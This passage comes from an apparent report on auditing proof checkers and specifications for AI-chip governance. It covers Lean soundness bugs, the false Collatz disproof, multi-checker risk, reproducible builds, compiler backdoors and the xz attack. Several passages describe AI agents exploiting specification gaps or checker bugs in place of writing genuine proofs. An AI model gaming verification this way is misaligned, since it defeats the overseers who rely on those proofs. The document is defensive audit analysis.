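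Testing small variations of the right answer matters because random values rarely meet most of the requirements. One published specification required a number in binary with "db" at each end, so that zero becomes "db0db". Random text would almost never begin and end with "db". The tool changed one character of the right answer and found that the specification also accepted "db/db". To convert characters into digits, the specification subtracted the code for "0" from each character's code. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers returns zero when the result would be negative, so "/", which has a lower code than "0", also counted as zero.

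A post on Sergey's blog, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), reports property-based tests of 292 human-written entries from two public benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. The tests flagged 31 entries, about 10 per cent. In nearly all of them the specification permitted too much, though in one the fault was in the reference program. The benchmarks' creators had vetted these entries as models for others to follow, and have since acknowledged almost all the defects.

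Random testing found the 13 problems in VERINA in nine minutes. An AI prover that compared the specifications with newly generated ones took about eight hours but helped find three more. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the strongest AI agents working on CLEVER consistently identified errors in its specifications and programs, and in several cases proved corrected versions.

The method suits questions with one right answer, such as whether a chip rule should permit a given job. It works less well when a specification deliberately leaves a choice open, like the order of items in a list. It also depends on well-chosen examples. Feng and colleagues had an AI write specifications for 188 problems, and three still had the wrong requirements after testing. They were too strict in unusual cases that none of the examples covered.

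*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes specifications for existing C programs. After a specification passes verification, a separate AI agent assesses whether it is strong enough to be useful, and can send it back for strengthening. On 50 programs from real projects, the system achieved 96.82 per cent precision and 88.95 per cent recall, so it was better at avoiding wrong requirements than at including all the right ones. But a specification drawn from existing code can accurately describe a program that does the wrong thing, so an authority shouldn't use one as evidence of what the program was supposed to do.

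### When there is no specification to test

All these methods start from a written requirement. If part of a system has no requirements, they have nothing to mutate or check for vacuity.

This happened with lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original data. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has proofs about the compression format too. In 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the attack wouldn't know the code was verified.

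In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did crash the program with a 156-byte archive whose header listed several exabytes of data. The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size. No theorems covered the code that reads archive headers. The agent also found a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that all compiled Lean programs use and all proofs about them rely on.

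An AI chip could have the same kind of hole. A perfect rule about licences would not help if the code that reads licence files had no specification and a malformed file could make the chip skip the rule. An auditor should therefore list every component that handles outside data and find the requirement that covers it. A missing requirement counts as a finding even if nobody has found a bug. Fuzzing the finished system also helps, because it can expose faults in places no requirement covers.

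### Accidents and deliberate weakening

The methods so far look for a mismatch between what the authors wrote and what they meant. A tool can find a case that looks odd, but a person has to decide whether the authors intended it. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that no algorithm can ensure a match, because the intent exists only in informal language. Even if the signing states confirmed that they meant to exempt their own data centres, that would not make the exemption safe.

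Even accidental gaps in a specification are dangerous, because under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme an untrusted AI may write both a program and its proof. An AI looking for the easiest program to prove would have a reason to find every gap, including ones no human programmer would have used.

Someone who weakens a specification on purpose is harder to catch, because they can run these public tools before publishing and adjust the text until the tools raise no alarms. One harmless example is enough to pass a vacuity check, and a requirement can mention every input without constraining it much. Mutation testing of the specification is especially easy to defeat if the same people supply the program. It reveals differences between the specification and the program, and Goldweber and colleagues note that it may find nothing if both contain the same weakness.

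Random testing is unlikely to find an exception that depends on a secret value. If a rule permits any job whose licence has one particular 64-bit serial number, a tester who tried a million numbers a second for a year would have less than one chance in 500,000 of finding it. An auditor would do better to use a solver to check whether the rule permits any job above 10^26 operations. Because this rule checks the serial number by plain comparison, the solver would return the number immediately.

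The tools are still worth running on a suspect entry. They find gaps that look like honest mistakes, and someone may choose such a gap deliberately so they can claim it was a mistake.

### A private set of forbidden cases

An auditor can make it harder to tune a specification to the tests by keeping some of them secret. Swamy and Lahiri suggest something similar for AI agents, which might write specifications that fit only the known tests. One set of agents would write the tests and withhold them from the agents that write the proofs, as teachers do with programming assignments. It also helps if the tests come from people trying to find failures. *Verus-SpecGym*, a system for evaluating AI-written specifications, uses edge cases that programming contestants wrote to defeat each other's solutions.

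For the chip rule, a private set might begin with cases like these:

| Case | Required answer | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations, ten-day-old licence | refuse | "or" in place of "and" |
| 10^25 operations on a model that has already used 10^25 | refuse | a count that ignores earlier jobs |
| The same, but the earlier job ran last month | refuse | a total that resets each month |
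| 10^24 operations, licence dated ten years ahead | refuse | no lower limit on the licence's age |
| 10^20 operations, valid one-day-old licence | permit | a rule that permits nothing |

The last row is necessary because a rule that refused everything would pass the other four. Each case should record plain facts, such as how many operations each earlier job performed, and *ops(j)* should be calculated from those facts using the new specification, so that a changed definition affects the result.

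Before an approval appears in the log, the auditor can combine the whole set of cases with a long random number and publish a hash of the result. The hash reveals nothing useful about the cases, and the random number stops the authority from checking guesses against the hash. If the new specification permits a forbidden job, the auditor publishes the set and the number. Anyone can then confirm that the auditor didn't invent the case after the approval appeared.

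Auditors should run the set only on entries in the log, never on drafts, because an authority that could submit draft after draft would learn a little about the set from each result. After publishing the set, an auditor needs new cases, since the authority could fix only the published ones and leave similar cases unfixed. New cases could come from surviving mutants, past incidents and variations on the old ones. Where possible, each case should be widened to a range, such as every job above 10^26 operations, so that a solver can search all of it. Several auditors with separate sets would be better than one, because a leak from one of them would not expose the other sets.

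The auditor's cases can also be wrong. If the signing states openly raise the limit to 10^26, a case that forbids 5 × 10^25 operations no longer describes an agreed rule. The auditor should withdraw it and record why, or argue publicly that the old limit was right. Keeping it in the set would make a policy disagreement look like a technical failure.

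## Auditing a new version of the proof checker

Every test of a specification depends on the proof checker rejecting invalid proofs. If the checker accepts one, an operator can submit a forbidden program with an invalid proof that it obeys the rules, and the chip will run it, even if the specification is perfect.

Logicians write False for a statement that can't be true, such as 0 = 1. Like a contradiction in the world model, a proof of False is enough to prove any other statement. In Lean, this step takes one line:

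```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Here *h* is a proof of False, and *P* can be any statement, including that a given program obeys the specification. A stricter specification wouldn't help, because the stricter statement follows from False too. Most soundness bugs are this serious. For example, if a bug lets a checker accept a proof that 7 is even, the checker will also accept the ordinary proof that 7 is odd, and the two together prove False.

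A saboteur could create a soundness bug just by leaving out one check, which honest programmers also do by mistake. VulnCheck's advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* describes a July 2026 Lean bug in which a missing check allowed proofs of False. It rates the bug as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10, and classifies it as "type confusion", a standard category of programming mistake. An auditor who found the same omission in an AI chip's checker couldn't tell from the code whether somebody had planted it, so the audit should look for soundness bugs of any origin.

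### Reviewing the change to the kernel

The auditor first needs to know which changes could affect what the checker accepts. Lean 4.33.0, released in August 2026, contained 208 changes. Lean's release notes (2026) list 12 of them as soundness fixes or other improvements to the kernel, but a thirteenth, which limits how deeply the kernel can recurse, appears under another heading. Comparing the kernel's source code in the two versions is therefore safer than relying on the notes.

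For each change, the auditor asks whether the new version could accept a proof that the old one rejected. No program can answer this for every checker, but a human reader can often answer it for a single change. For example, an extra check can only make the kernel reject more proofs, while a shortcut may make it accept more.

A shortcut in Lean's kernel caused a soundness bug. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored each positive result and combined them, so if it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A as equal to C. A reviewer could easily have approved this, because equality works that way in mathematics. But the kernel's result for A and C now depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. According to Lean's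 release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), a crafted input could use this inconsistency to derive False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug with the help of the company's internal models. The kernel now reuses a result only for the same pair of expressions.

Chips could also run the old and new checkers and accept a proof only if both accept it, as with the combined chip rule. A fault only in the new version would then do no harm. However, the combination would reject any proof that needs a new feature, and it wouldn't help if both versions had the same fault.

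The review has to cover more than the kernel. Lean 4.33.1 also fixed a fault in the Lean runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this count could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data, which an attacker could use to produce a proof of False. The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those older versions. A log entry for a checker should therefore list every library it uses, and the auditor should treat a new library version as a change to the checker. Reviewing the source code does not show whether the program on the chip matches it.

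### Running proofs with known answers

Next, the auditor runs the new version on proofs already known to be valid or invalid. By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean's proof checkers, had 36 checkers, 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It also had 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. The official kernel gave the right answer on all 247 valid and invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

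Rejecting a valid proof is a less serious mistake than accepting an invalid one. The checker lean4lean rejects 7 of the valid proofs, which would be a nuisance for chip owners, but accepting even one invalid proof should stop an approval.

These tests mainly catch faults that somebody has already thought of. In March 2026, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It also found some in two Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. Yet Lean's release notes for July and August list at least seven soundness bugs in that kernel. The bug in VulnCheck's advisory was already present in March, since the advisory lists every version of Lean 4 before the July fix as affected.

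Not all of these bugs would matter for a chip. Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found the one that Lean 4.32.1 fixed on 22 July. A malicious program can exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, and according to Lean's release notes for that version (2026), such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Other bugs still work when the proof is exported to a file and checked by a separate program. A chip would be exposed to these bugs because it would receive proofs as files.

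The Arena's tests are public, so the auditor should add private ones, as when auditing a specification. One way to make them is to take valid proofs and damage each in one place. It also makes sense to have the strongest available AI model search for a proof of False that the new kernel accepts, with advice from people who know the code. If the model finds one, the approval should stop. Otherwise, the auditor should record which model it was and how long it searched.

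### Rechecking old proofs with other checkers

The auditor then takes the proofs that chips have already accepted and runs them through the new version and several independent checkers. If the new version rejects one, it may have become too strict, or the old version may have accepted a false proof. In the second case, chips may still be running a program that nobody has shown to be safe. The auditor should also keep proofs that the old version rejected, since the new version could wrongly accept one.

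Lean users can do much of this with one command. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the command exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, which isolates the checker from the rest of the computer. In its strictest mode, the command runs four more kernels. It also runs a build of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption instead of risking a wrong answer.

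Rechecking is practical for moderately large projects. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has about 2.5 million lines. According to the Arena, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check it, and the independent checker nanoda takes 16 minutes. But Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and one other project has over 50 million. De Moura acknowledges that the current method doesn't scale to projects this large. If safety proofs with detailed world models grew as large, auditors would have to start with the proofs behind programs that are still running.

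### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It did not contain *sorry*, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

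de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes what went wrong. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2.

The disproof had exploited two unrelated bugs. When a data type contains itself inside another data type, Lean's official kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle it. In some cases, the kernel dropped certain parameters during this step and never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but it failed to verify a type name in one kind of expression. The disproof put an expression of that kind in a parameter that the official kernel dropped.

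Jeremy Chen had already reported Nanoda's bug by then, and a fix had been available for a week, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and didn't include it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the timing was due to models becoming strong enough to find the Lean bug.

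The third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for this kind of data type was ported from the official code. If it had also been run, it would have been the third to accept a false proof.

Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what users write for the kernel, would have caught the bad definition, but the disproof used Lean's metaprogramming features to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting those features. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can bypass the front end in other ways, for example by writing compiled files directly. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, as would a chip that accepts proofs from strangers.

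Lean's release notes for the fix (2026) advise anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Updating would be harder for an authority for AI chips than for a Lean user. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what older copies fail to check, and every chip remains exposed until it has the new version. A week's wait in the log would lengthen that exposure. But a chip could install the fix at once if it ran the fixed version alongside the old one and required both to accept, since the pair can't accept anything the old version rejected.

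### Investigating every disagreement

When two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them may have an undiscovered fault. In a June talk, developers of Lean (2026) gave this as a reason to have several kernels. But some disagreements are harmless, so the auditor has to find the cause of each.

| Possible cause | Example from Lean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One checker has a soundness bug | An updated nanoda doesn't share either bug behind the Collatz disproof | Reduce the proof to a minimal case, fix the checker and recheck every proof it has accepted |
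| One checker is too strict | lean4lean rejects 7 valid proofs in the Arena | Confirm the proof by other means, then correct the checker |
| One checker lacks a feature | con-leche declines 9 of the Arena's tests | Find another independent checker that can handle the proof |
| The logic leaves the case open | The Arena's 30 corner cases | Have the authority decide the case and log the decision |

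Chips should refuse the proof until the auditor knows the cause. They should also treat a crash, a timeout or a declined proof as a refusal. Otherwise an attacker could write a proof that a strict checker can't process and rely on a more lenient one to accept it.

Checkers can also all accept a worthless proof even though none of them has a bug. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case where Lean had two versions of a function for extracting part of a text. When asked for one byte at an enormous position, the version used in logic returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean can optionally accept the result of running compiled code as an axiom, a statement that needs no proof. Trail of Bits combined the two results to derive a contradiction, and used that to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

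The kernel had worked correctly, since the conclusion followed from the axioms. The flaw was visible in the list of axioms, which had the three standard ones and a fourth from the compiled code. An approval for AI chips should therefore state exactly which axioms a proof may use, and the chips should reject any proof that uses others.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, also warns against trusting a proof just because it passes the checker. It describes AI-written Lean code as an important signal of correctness, but only after further tests. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests on that code.

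### How much another checker adds

Suppose a chip accepts a proof only if *k* checkers all accept it. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker can find a usable soundness bug in any one of them. If the checkers fail independently, the attacker succeeds with probability

```
p^k
```

When *p* is one in ten, two checkers reduce the risk to one in a hundred and three reduce it to one in a thousand. The Collatz disproof showed that a single proof can exploit a different bug in each checker, so the attacker doesn't need to find the same bug in all of them.

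The formula changes if one cause can defeat all the checkers together. Let *c* be the probability of such a common cause, and let *p* now be the probability of a usable bug in each checker when there is no common cause. The attacker then succeeds with probability

```
c + (1 − c) × p^k
```

The table uses *p* = 10 per cent and, for the last column, *c* = 1 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative.

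| Checkers | Attacker succeeds, no common cause | Attacker succeeds, with common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding a second checker removes most of the risk, but adding a fourth removes almost none, and no number of checkers can bring the risk below *c*. After the second or third, an authority would do better to reduce the common cause than to add another checker.

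John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were quite reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more often than independence would predict, and as many as eight failed together in a few cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem.

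Different Lean checkers have also accepted the same invalid proof. In August 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a logical statement. The bug had let the kernel accept an invalid proof, and Nanoda, an independent checker, had accepted it too. In the Arena, six of the 36 checkers accept one particular invalid proof.

The July and August release notes and de Moura's postmortem describe four bugs in the official kernel's logic where a false proof could reach a separate checker. An up-to-date nanoda would have caught three of them and missed one. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and they are not a random sample because people found these bugs by searching the official kernel. Still, if nanoda rarely fails and its failures were independent of the official kernel's, we would expect it to miss far fewer than one in four. With the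 illustrative numbers from the table, a false proof that passes one checker would also pass a second about 18 per cent of the time.

Some common causes of failure are easy to spot. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean comes directly from the official kernel, likely shares some of its bugs and isn't really independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork (a modified copy) of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. The developer of kiota states in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* that it is written from scratch and is not a fork of nanoda. An auditor should count families of code instead of programs, so the Arena's 36 checkers give a *k* below 36.

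Even related checkers can help, because they don't share every bug. Lean4lean had the official kernel's Collatz bug, but Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the August bug that made nanoda accept a false proof. If the official kernel, an updated nanoda and lean4lean had all checked those two false proofs, at least one checker would probably have rejected each proof. An attacker might still combine several bugs in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did.

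Better tools for attackers are a less obvious common cause. Suppose three checkers share no code, and *p* is 10 per cent for each in half of all years and 50 per cent in the other half, when a new AI model makes bugs easier to find in all of them. The average is 30 per cent, which would suggest that all three fail at a rate of 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The true rate is the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³, which is 6.3 per cent.

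All Lean checkers also depend on the same logic, and if that logic were contradictory, a correct checker would accept a proof of False. This risk is remote. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent when an axiom about infinitely many very large infinite sets is added. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that the two systems prove the same statements in a broad language for arithmetic. The 2026 bugs were programming mistakes, and none showed the logic to be contradictory.

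### Smaller kernels

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes the Collatz disproof as evidence that Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, prefers systems that start from a few simple rules and derive everything else from them. In such a system, recursive data types and functions are built outside the kernel. A mistake in one of them can make a proof fail, but it can't create a contradiction, because every step still has to follow the kernel's rules. Lean and Rocq handle much of this inside their kernels. Two of the bugs fixed in Lean in July and August were in its handling of nested types, the feature behind the Collatz disproof.

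De Moura puts more weight on having many kernels, each in its own process. Lean can export a proof as a complete object, so anyone can check it with a separate program. Paulson considers these stored proofs a waste of memory, and compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that also breaks down. In the older design he favours, the programming language lets users create theorems only through the rules of inference, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

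Events soon weakened this objection. By 1 August, an OpenAI model had found several more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Later that month, nanoda also caught two exploits of the shortcut for equality. In each case, though, someone was already looking for bugs in the official kernel. These cases show that a second checker can reject what the first accepts, but they don't show that one has ever revealed a bug in ordinary use.

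Paulson's objection to stored proofs is also less relevant to AI chips. A chip has to check proofs from untrusted sources, so it needs those proofs in some form. The case for a smaller kernel is stronger, because an auditor has less code to read and there are fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed. But the people who build the system would have to do a lot of tedious work, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks. Lean's users would also have to leave behind millions of lines of existing proofs if they switched. An authority that hadn't yet approved its first checker would have no existing proofs to leave behind, so it could choose a smaller logic from the start. It could still require several checkers for that logic.

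### Checkers that come with a proof

Programmers can also prove that a checker is sound. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with small kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate". Mario Carneiro's lean4lean has a similar aim for Lean. The paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs for parts of the kernel, and this work exposed one soundness bug. By August 2026, the proof of consistency didn't cover the data types involved in the Collatz disproof. De Moura's postmortem concludes that trying to finish that part would have revealed the bug behind the disproof.

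Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is itself written in Lean and comes with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which all of them hold. No structure can make False true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False if the theorem holds and the compiled program behaves as written. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

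AI models found many bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof they had asked for. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone told it to. That is mildly reassuring about honest operators, but an operator who wanted to run a forbidden program could tell an agent to exploit a bug.

The guarantee depends on the proof's assumption that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through. The Arena's large tests include an export named con-leche. Both nanoda and lean4lean accept it, which makes such a mistake less likely.

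Like the official kernel, con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, with a proof that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean and Rust have the same compiler or runtime bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such faults. The checkers aren't otherwise independent, since con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm.

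If an authority logs a soundness proof with each checker, it has to repair that proof whenever it changes the checker, and the repair should fail if the change made the checker unsound. Breitner is already doing this for con-leche as Lean's developers simplify the official kernel. The auditor can then spend less time on the changed code, but has to confirm that the theorem still means what it did before. For example, if someone redefined "accepts" to cover only proofs without nested types, the proof could succeed again while the checker remained unsound. Comparator could catch this change by comparing the theorem and its definitions with the previous version's.

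## Confirming that the checker that runs is the one that was reviewed

People review a proof checker by reading its source code, but a chip runs the binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from that source. Somebody who controls the build could put a soundness bug into the binary and leave the source clean. A review of the source would then be accurate but would miss the bug.

### Source, recipe and binary

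A log entry for a checker can commit to its source code, its build recipe, its binary, or some combination. Existing logs differ in this. Google's entries for Pixel phones identify a finished system image but don't provide the means to rebuild it. According to transparency.dev, entries in the USB armory's firmware log identify the source code, the build tools and the resulting binary.

| The entry commits to | What an auditor can do | What remains unknown |
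|---|---|---|
| Source only | Review the code | What the chips run |
| Binary only | Confirm that a chip has the approved file | Which source the file came from |
| Source and binary | Review the code and identify the file | Whether the one produced the other |
| Source, recipe and binary | Rebuild the file and compare | Whether the compiler is honest |

### Rebuilding a logged binary

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the binary. Many builds fail this test for mundane reasons. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) lists timestamps as the most common cause, followed by the names of the build folders. Two honest people who compile the same program on different days can therefore get different hashes.

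The USB armory shows why reproducibility matters for locked devices. F-Secure's *Armory Drive* (2023) describes firmware that turns this small computer into an encrypted drive. Installing a release signed by F-Secure permanently fuses the company's public keys into the device, which from then on accepts only F-Secure's releases. Owners can't replace the firmware with a copy they compiled themselves, and an AI chip that accepts only approved checkers would put its owner in the same position. Barisani, in *Armored Witness*, argues that reproducible builds and a tamper-evident log together let people verify such firmware anyway. To check an entry, anyone can

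1. download the source code at the exact version that the entry identifies;
2. install the build tools that the entry lists, and compile the code;
3. hash the result and compare it with the hash in the entry.

A related device, the ArmoredWitness, countersigns the checkpoints of public logs and has its own firmware log. ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* reproduces a real entry from that log, which lists the source version, the compiler version (TamaGo 1.22.0) and eleven settings, four of which are public keys. An auditor should review such settings as carefully as the code, because a different key could change whose signatures a device accepts, even if the source is identical.

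The project also has a monitor that rebuilds every new entry. In the sample output in ArmoredWitness' *verify build*, one of four entries failed to reproduce. The hash of the monitor's build matched the one in the next entry, which was for the same component at a different source version. Something outside the logged source, such as an unrecorded setting, had probably affected the original binary. This looks more like a mistake than an attack, but the hashes alone can't confirm that, so the monitor keeps the files from the failed build for someone to examine.

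### How much software builds reproducibly

In May 2026, Levsen reported that independent rebuilds matched 95.6 per cent of the packages for ordinary PCs in Debian's current release and 97.2 per cent in the next one. Debian now holds back new packages that don't reproduce, and existing ones that have stopped reproducing, though its release team can make exceptions. The match rate was lower for security updates to the current release, at 82.7 per cent. Only 15 source packages caused the failures, but the lower rate matters for an authority for AI chips because auditors would have the least time to examine an urgent fix to a checker.

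Progress elsewhere is uneven. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) studied over 709,000 builds from the Nix package collection and found reproducibility rates between 69 and 91 per cent from 2017 to 2023. Embedded build dates caused about 15 per cent of the failures. *SoK* (2025), a survey of scripting languages, cites tests in which all the NodeJS packages were reproducible without changes, compared with 12.2 per cent of the Python packages and none of the Ruby ones. According to Cannon's *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026), Python's main package index still had no defined way to do reproducible builds in August 2026.

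A proof checker is small compared with a Linux distribution, so an authority could reasonably require every approved checker to be exactly reproducible from its source code. Chips could enforce this by running a checker only after several independent rebuilders had signed the same hash. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, reports a demonstration of a Debian system set up to install only reproducible packages. Levsen, who runs Debian's rebuilding service, urges others to set up their own so that users don't have to trust his.

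### A corrupt compiler

Everyone who rebuilds the checker from the logged recipe uses the same compiler. If that compiler adds something harmful, every rebuild will contain it, and the hashes will still match.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how somebody could hide such a compiler. Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. But people normally compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, so Thompson also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new binary. He could then delete them from the source. Every later compiler built this way would still contain them, with "no trace in source anywhere".

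A compiler corrupted in this way could recognise the source code of a proof checker and leave out one of its checks. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the checker's source or in the compiler's.

### Diverse double-compiling

An auditor might think of compiling the checker with an unrelated compiler and comparing the two binaries. This doesn't work, because two honest compilers almost always produce different machine code from the same source. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that avoids the problem by compiling twice. Let A be the suspect compiler, and let T be an unrelated one that can compile A's source code. In the simplest case, A's makers say that they built it by compiling its source with a previous build of the same source. The auditor computes

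```
stage1 = A's source, compiled by T
stage2 = A's source, compiled by stage1
```

and compares stage2 with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, stage1 and A have different machine code because different compilers produced them, but both are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. A's makers produced A by compiling that source with an honest build of it, and the auditor produced stage2 the same way, so A and stage2 should be identical. If A contains Thompson's changes, stage2 won't, because neither T nor the source contained them, and the comparison will fail.

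Wheeler gives a formal proof that a match means A corresponds to its source code, on several assumptions:

- T, the computer that runs the test and the tool that compares the results contain nothing that would affect the outcome;
- T gives every construct in A's source the meaning that the source requires;
- A's source describes a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input;
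- the auditor has the right source code, including the source of the earlier compiler if A's makers used a different version to build it.

T can be slow, and it only needs to support the features that the source uses. It could even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test.

An attacker could pass the test with a corrupt compiler only by corrupting T in a matching way. Auditors can make this harder by repeating the test with several compilers and not announcing which ones they will use, or by writing one privately. Wheeler argues that the shared failures Knight and Leveson found hardly affect this test, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying attack by accident.

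The test worked on GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and it exposed a small compiler that researchers had corrupted on purpose. But a mismatch shows only that some assumption failed. When Wheeler tested a small C compiler called tcc, one cause of a mismatch was an ordinary bug in how tcc handled certain numbers. Wheeler also had trouble recreating the Fedora distribution's copy of GCC, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because distributors don't always record how they built their compilers. An authority should therefore log a build recipe for the compiler as well as for the checker.

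Another approach is to avoid relying on an existing large compiler binary. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how some Linux developers start from a tiny program, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Developers of Guix, one Linux distribution, have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes, few enough for a person to check each one.

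Either way, the auditor has to review the compiler's source code, because an accurate translation will include any harmful change written there.

### What the xz release files contained

If the source code that is built differs from the source code that was reviewed, an attacker doesn't need a corrupt compiler. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed two file-transfer programs and replaced the releases with harmful ones, which stayed up for several days, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026). The xz incident of 2024 was harder to detect because the attacker was one of the project's maintainers.

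XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent years making useful contributions and gained the authority to publish releases. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight harmful commits (recorded changes) among all this work. Larhzu (2024), the project's original maintainer, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the release files for the two harmful versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

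Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor because failed remote logins on his test machines were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced both problems to xz. Most of the harmful material was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the part that activated it was only in the release files. Version 5.6.0 had been out for just under five weeks, and few distributions had adopted it outside their pre-release versions.

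A log of the repository's source code would have recorded the disguised test files without the part that made them dangerous. An auditor who built xz from that source would have got a harmless program. A log of the release files would have shown two releases with valid signatures from an authorised maintainer, so an identity monitor would have detected nothing unusual.

To catch the attack, someone had to check the release files against the repository. Malka says that comparing them directly produces too many false alarms, because maintainers legitimately add things like manual pages and setup scripts to a release. He proposes building the program from each and comparing the binaries. Because xz builds reproducibly, the binaries should be identical if the additions are harmless. But the builds have to run in the right environment. Freund found that the harmful part activated only during certain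 distributions' package builds, so a comparison elsewhere might have shown no difference. Even in the right environment, the binaries would have matched if Jia Tan had also put the activating part in the repository.

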